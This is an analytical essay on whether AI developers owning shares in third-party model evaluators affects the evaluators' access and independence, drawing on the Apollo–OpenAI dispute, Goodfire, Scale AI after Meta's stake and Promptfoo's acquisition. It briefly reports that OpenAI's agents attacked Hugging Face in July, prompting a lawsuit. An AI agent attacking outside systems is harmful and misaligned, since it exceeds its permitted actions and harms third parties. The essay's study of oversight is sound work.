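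By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that this part was the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and that Apollo could request more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) points out that neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI is blocking the assessment or has only been slow to widen it. Researchers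 at Nightingale expect Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

### What four cases can establish

Apollo, METR and Transluce gained access without any known developer as a shareholder, and Goodfire gained it with investment from a rival of OpenAI. OpenAI isn't known to own part of any of the four, so a stake was not necessary for the access they received. Goodfire is an especially clear example because it and OpenAI discussed a purchase, dropped it, and agreed to work together anyway. According to the theory of hold-up, Goodfire is also the evaluator in which a stake would be most valuable, if it has to adapt its software to OpenAI's models.

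The November agreements don't show whether a stake would have brought an evaluator more access. That would require comparing an evaluator that OpenAI partly owned with a similar one that it didn't, and OpenAI isn't known to have owned part of any of the four. Anthropic's stake in Goodfire doesn't help, because nobody expects a shareholder to get an evaluator access to a competitor's models.

Four assessors would be too few to show that a stake gets an evaluator more access, even if OpenAI had owned part of one and that one had received the deepest access. If ownership made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance of that result. With 12 assessors, three of them partly owned by OpenAI, the chance that those three would take the top three places by luck is only 1 in 220. Even that result would not show that ownership led to the access, because a developer might buy shares in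 the evaluators it already trusts with its secrets. The trust would then explain both the stake and the access.

An evaluator's access also depends on what its work requires, whoever owns it. Goodfire needs access to a model's internals because its software studies them, while Transluce is reviewing tests and can do much of its work from documents and transcripts. OpenAI may also have chosen Goodfire because of particular people who work there. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that during the talks Altman was especially interested in the research of Nick Cammarata, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire.

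Of OpenAI's reasons for withholding material from Apollo, a stake might reduce the worry about intellectual property. It would do little for security and would not make Apollo's tools any easier to connect to OpenAI's systems. A stake would help with intellectual property mainly if it gave OpenAI a say over whom Apollo hired, which other clients it took on or what it published, and those rights would do the most damage to Apollo's independence. A small passive stake would be safer for Apollo's judgment but would give OpenAI little reason to share more.

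A stake could still change attitudes in ways that no contract shows. Engineers at a developer that had invested in an evaluator might be quicker to explain which log files matter, or to fix a broken connection outside working hours. Supporters of such stakes can fairly argue that the dispute with Apollo arose because the developer granted access without much interest in the evaluator's success. Anthropic's dealings with METR partly weaken that argument, since Anthropic agreed to employee-level access for an organisation it can't own.

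### Public pressure and law

OpenAI had other reasons to give evaluators more access in November. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had alarmed people in the field, its main rival had promised embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had signed the White House Accord. These events would have put pressure on the company regardless of who owned the evaluators.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents is a less likely cause, because the companies had settled at least one agreement before the state sued. Transluce's account of its agreement is dated Friday, 13 November, and the state filed its case the following week, the same week as the announcement. OpenAI may still have expected a suit and wanted assessors in place when it came.

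One weakness of relying on this kind of pressure for access is that the developer gets credit for the announcement, and few members of the public will notice whether an assessor can read Slack messages or only monitoring records. The developer also has less reason to grant the next request once the news fades. Apollo complained publicly less than a month into the programme, perhaps to keep the pressure up.

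Law can be a more durable basis for access. American listed companies let their auditors see the books because they can't file valid annual accounts without an audit. Those auditors have had deep access for decades while the SEC has banned clients from holding stakes in them. If Illinois's new law gives AI auditors a clear right to see training records and interview staff, they won't need a shareholder's goodwill to do so. If it leaves access to negotiation, they will be in roughly Apollo's position, but with a deadline.

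A legal right to access is least useful when the auditor doesn't know what to ask for, because a developer can comply with every request without mentioning an experiment that went badly. Interviews with staff the auditor chooses would help, as would protection for employees who volunteer information. An equity stake would help only if it made the developer want the auditor to find the problem, which a small stake would rarely do.

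### Disclosures that would answer the question

Researchers could learn a good deal if evaluators published every access request they made, its date, and whether the developer agreed. Transluce has promised to report what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If all four assessors published such records in the same format, readers could at least compare how each was treated.

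To detect the effect of ownership, researchers would also need to know when a developer invested in an evaluator and what rights it received. Suppose an evaluator makes 40 access requests to a developer in the year before the developer buys shares in it, and 40 in the year after. The developer grants 24 in the first year and 34 in the second, an increase from 60% to 85%. Over the same two years, its approval rate for evaluators it has no stake in rises from 60% to 80% because of public pressure. The stake would then account for about 5 of the 25 percentage points, but someone who looked only at the part-owned evaluator would attribute all 25 to the stake.

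Counts of approved requests could mislead, because evaluators learn not to ask for what they won't get, and a timid one might have every request approved. The records should therefore list what the evaluator wanted at the outset, as METR did when it published its proposal for an alignment assessment. They should also include fees, since a paying client may cooperate more to get value for its money.

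Goodfire and Anthropic could settle part of the question now by publishing the rights attached to the 2025 investment and saying whether Goodfire had access to Claude's internal workings before it, after it or not at all. Anthropic could also say whether it gave the same access to interpretability groups in which it owned no shares. OpenAI could disclose whether its agreement with Goodfire includes an option to buy shares or a right to match another company's offer. If it does, even the clearest example of access without ownership would involve a claim on future ownership.

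## Whether rival developers still trust a part-owned evaluator

Goodfire's other customers would also want to know about any such option. An evaluator that works for several developers learns secrets from all of them, so if it sells shares to one, the others may stop hiring it. If evaluators stand to lose enough business this way, they will turn down investment from developers even without a rule against it.

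### How a stake can expose a rival

If a developer owns 10% of an evaluator that also tests its main competitor's models, it can learn the competitor's secrets without stealing them. The developer may have a contractual right to quarterly accounts that break down orders by client. If the competitor's spending on hacking tests doubles in May, the developer can guess that a model with new hacking skills will come out in the summer. It would learn more if it had an observer on the evaluator's board, because directors discuss which clients need extra staff and why.

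Leaks through staff are harder to prevent. An analyst who evaluates the competitor's unreleased model and later works with the shareholder's engineers can't forget what she saw. She may steer them away from an approach she knows has failed, without telling them how she knows. The evaluator could keep separate teams for the two developers, but a small firm may have only one specialist in a subject.

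The competitor also has to worry about biased comparisons. If the evaluator ranks the competitor's model below the shareholder's, customers may believe the result, and the competitor will struggle to show that the tests were unfair.

An evaluator with no developer among its shareholders avoids these worries, so it can win work from developers that would never share an evaluator owned by one of them. Selling a stake to a developer gives up some of that neutrality, so the price of the shares ought to make up for the lost business.

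### How start-ups protect themselves from corporate investors

Founders in other industries have long faced a similar choice, because a company that invests in a start-up may copy its technology. In *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009) studied 1,646 start-ups funded in the 1990s. Where intellectual property had weak legal protection, a start-up was less likely to get money from a corporation if its invention targeted that corporation's industry, but such deals were more likely where protection was strong.

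This seems to conflict with Dushnitsky and Lenox's finding that companies invest more in industries with weak protection. Both can be true if companies prefer to invest where copying is easy, while start-ups there avoid the investors best placed to copy them. Founders of evaluators have good reason to be wary of investment from developers that do their own testing, because an evaluator's test methods are easy to copy once seen and these developers could use them at once.

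In *Swimming with Sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt followed 701 American technology start-ups through 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. All the start-ups had attracted professional investors, so their founders could usually choose between a venture fund and a corporation. The "sharks" are the corporations, which have more to offer but may take the start-up's technology. About one round in five included a corporation, and 55% of the start-ups accepted a corporate investor at some point.

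The table shows how the probability of a corporate investment changed when each factor rose by one standard deviation.

| Factor | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| Amount of money the start-up needed | +10% |
| Its industry's need for factories and equipment | +4% |
| Lateness of the funding round | +4% |
| Strength of trade secrets in its industry | +2% |
| Strength of patents in its industry | No significant effect |

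Katila and colleagues treat the last three as defences. By a late round, a start-up usually has a finished product and settled plans, and its earlier investors can help it resist a corporation. Trade secrets work because, unlike patents, they don't require the start-up to make its invention public. Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger later found that start-ups with weak secrecy or timing defences could rely on their relationships with other investors and partners instead (summarised in Battistini, 2015, *Social defences, technology ventures and funding partners*).

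Founders described some simpler precautions in interviews. One let a large company resell her start-up's product but gave it no board seat or shares. Another preferred corporate investors to be advisers or observers, so that the board could still meet without them. An investor at a corporation said he reassured founders by offering ordinary terms, not asking for exclusivity, and welcoming a second corporation into the round.

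The research shows which deals went ahead, but not whether start-ups with these defences lost less of their technology. Corporations may also prefer to invest in late rounds because by then they can see which start-ups are good.

These defences protect a start-up's own inventions, but an evaluator also has to protect its clients' secrets. Waiting for a later funding round may not help, because the evaluator will hold more of those secrets by then. Secrecy is more useful. An evaluator could refuse to give the investor information rights, exclude it from discussions of other clients, and log who opens each client's files, though a rival would still have to trust the evaluator to do so.

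### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI, which mainly sells training data, is the best-documented case of a part-owned company losing rival developers' trust. It pays people to write and label examples that developers use to improve their models. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, and Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work.

Meta's shares carry no votes, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). But Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, stayed on Scale's board, and Scale AI (2026) named him as its chairman when it appointed a new chief executive in July. He chairs a company that sells to Meta's competitors, a connection that a rule based only on voting shares would not cover.

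Google, Scale's largest customer, decided to leave within days of the Meta deal, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. Microsoft and xAI were also pulling back. Scale's customers often gave it proprietary data and prototype products, and Reuters' sources said developers feared Meta could learn their research priorities and plans.

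OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. Just after the deal, its finance chief said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale (Fortune, 2025). Days later, the company confirmed that it was phasing out the work, but said that it had started before Meta invested (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). OpenAI also denied that it was leaving because of the risk to its trade secrets.

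The Meta deal probably triggered Google's decision to leave Scale, since Google moved to end all its key contracts that same week. But customers also had other reasons to leave. Google had been looking for additional suppliers for more than a year. *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* (Jackson, 2025) describes how Scale had left confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in online documents that anyone could open.

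In April 2025, Scale expected revenue of $2 billion for the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025). Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that actual revenue was just under $1 billion. Start-ups' forecasts are often optimistic, so Meta's stake may explain only part of the shortfall. Revenue still grew from $870 million in 2024, as Scale moved towards building AI applications for large companies and governments.

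Scale's finance chief said in November 2025 that the company was "not captive to Meta" and still worked with all the major AI developers (Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky*, 2025). But Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* reports that several longtime customers stopped working with Scale after the Meta deal. During 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI developers. It has survived largely by selling something else to other kinds of customers, which an evaluator of frontier models might find harder to do.

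### Scale's public rankings

Scale also evaluates models. Scale AI's *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), which announced a set of public leaderboards, described the company as a "third-party model evaluator trusted by leading AI labs". Scale expanded this work after Meta invested, adding a ranking based on users' votes in September 2025 (Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025)) and turning its evaluation lab into a larger research group, Scale Labs, in March 2026.

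In late 2026, the front page of Scale Labs showed 19 rankings. Meta's models led at least five of them, and competitors' models led at least 12. Meta's models took the top three places in three of those it led, which cover finance, law and support for people in crisis. Meta's models may be good at these tasks. Or Scale might have favoured its part-owner, or the training data it sells to Meta might resemble the test questions. The rankings can't show which explanation is right, but another firm could test the same models on similar questions of its own.

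Rivals' models can appear in the rankings even if the rivals don't trust Scale, because anyone who pays for access to a released model can usually test it without the developer's help. Liu (2026) points out in *Introducing Scale Labs* that leading developers have cited Scale's benchmarks in their system cards, but a developer can run a published benchmark itself. It would be a better sign of trust if a competitor of Meta gave Scale an unreleased model to test.

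### How far the Scale case applies to evaluators

An embedded evaluator may see more sensitive material than a data supplier. OpenAI's assessors, for instance, have access to unfinished models and monitoring records. If one developer bought 49% of such an evaluator and hired its founder, the other developers would have at least as much reason to leave as Scale's customers did.

Most stakes would be much smaller, though, and would leave the founder in place. Goodfire is a better example of those. Anthropic owned part of it, probably less than 2%, and OpenAI still gave Goodfire deep access to internal models. OpenAI may have checked first that Anthropic's shares gave it no right to information about other clients.

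The two cases provide little evidence about stakes between 2% and 49%, where a limit of 5% or 10% would fall. They also differ in too many ways to show whether rivals care more about the size of a stake, the rights attached to it or the founder's new job.

### Promptfoo under OpenAI

A developer can sometimes buy a whole testing company without visibly driving away rivals' customers. Promptfoo makes software that companies use to test their AI applications for security flaws and other faults. It can also compare models from different developers, including Anthropic and Google. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company, which investors had last valued at about $85.5 million, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo To Boost AI Agent Security* (2026).

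Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the software would remain open source, so anyone could read and reuse its code, and that it would still work with models from many developers. They said more than 350,000 developers had used it and 130,000 used it each month. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* called the open-source promise "the line to watch".

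OpenAI seems to have kept the promise so far. Cankurt's *Promptfoo*, a review updated in November 2026, lists new releases and continued support for Anthropic's and Google's models. The core software still has the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it. The review gives the same figure of 350,000 developers that the founders gave in March, so we can't tell from it whether users have left since.

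Future user numbers will be hard to interpret too. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled its own hosted testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November and recommended Promptfoo as a replacement. If many OpenAI customers switch to Promptfoo, its total number of users could rise even if some customers of OpenAI's competitors leave.

Promptfoo's users have protections that an evaluator's clients lack. The migration guide from OpenAI explains that users can run tests on their own computers, so they don't have to share the results with Promptfoo's staff. They can read the code to check whether a test favours OpenAI's models, and if they dislike a change they can keep using an older copy. OpenAI can still influence the software in less obvious ways, for example by supporting its own new models first.

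An embedded evaluator's staff have to see the developer's secrets, and clients depend on their judgment. The evaluator could address the worry about leaks by releasing its testing tools as open source for each developer to run in-house, but the developer would then be testing itself, and outsiders would lose the independent verdict.

### One investor's money against two clients' fees

Suppose four developers each pay an evaluator $5 million a year. When one leaves, the evaluator can cut $2 million a year in costs, leaving it $3 million a year worse off. One of the four offers $10 million for newly issued shares. If the evaluator accepts and two of the other three leave in response, it is $6 million a year worse off, and the investment covers that loss for 20 months.

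That is the right comparison only if nobody else would invest. If a venture fund would pay $8 million for the same shares, the developer's offer is worth $2 million more, and the evaluator would lose that much in four months without the two clients.

| | A fund offers $8 million | No other investor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cash from the developer | $2 million | $10 million |
| Time before the lost fees cancel it out | 4 months | 20 months |
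| Chance of losing both clients at which the extra cash no longer pays | 11% | 56% |

The last row assumes that the two clients either both stay or both leave for three years. If they leave, the evaluator loses $18 million. With the fund available, even an 11% chance of losing them makes the developer's offer a bad one. Without the fund, the evaluator might accept even if it thought the clients were as likely to leave as to stay. The right-hand column makes the developer's offer look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the value of the shares the evaluator gives up.

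Goodfire seems to have reasoned similarly when it held back from a sale to OpenAI, reportedly in part so it could sell to several developers.

A rich developer can sometimes pay enough for a stake to outweigh the lost business. Two months before the Meta deal, Scale had been discussing a valuation of $25 billion, at which 49% would have cost $12.25 billion. Meta paid about $2 billion more than that, a premium ten times what Google had planned to spend with Scale in 2025. Some of the premium was presumably for Wang. Reuters expected the deal to be a boon for Scale's investors and its current and former employees, so Scale's owners could profit from a sale that drove away its largest customer.

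### Where the market penalty fails

The penalty disappears when an evaluator has only one client. If the firm in the example worked for a single developer, it could sell that developer 10% of its shares without losing any current revenue. It might struggle to win other developers as clients later, but founders who need money this year may not give that much weight. Outsiders have more reason to worry about this evaluator than about one with four clients, because the same developer provides all its fees and some of its capital. The theory of hold-up also predicts that stakes will be most attractive in this situation, where an evaluator has built its tools around one developer's systems.

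Having several clients doesn't help much if one of them pays far more than the rest. An evaluator that earned $17 million from one developer and $1 million from each of three others could lose two of the small clients and keep 90% of its revenue.

Clients also can't object to a stake they don't know about. Meta's purchase made headlines around the world, but a $1 million investment in a start-up can easily go unreported. A large developer can demand a list of shareholders before it signs a contract, but a hospital that reads the evaluator's report on a model can't.

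Even well-informed clients will leave an evaluator only over conduct that harms them. Rival developers object to leaks and to harsh treatment of their own models, but they have no commercial reason to object if an evaluator is lenient towards everyone. An evaluator could keep all its clients by protecting their secrets and passing all their models. The risk of losing clients therefore protects developers from one another more than it protects the public from bad evaluations.

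Leaving must also be practical. Scale's customers could turn to Turing, Labelbox, Handshake or Mercor, which were eager for the work. Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and Turing's called neutrality "essential", though both had an interest in saying so. In a speciality with only two evaluators, a developer may have to keep using one that its competitor partly owns. Where no law requires outside evaluations, it might stop commissioning them.

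Reforms aimed at fees could weaken the penalty further. If a clearinghouse assigned the evaluators, a developer that distrusted an evaluator's shareholders couldn't hire someone else, so the clearinghouse would have to check for stakes held by competitors before each assignment.
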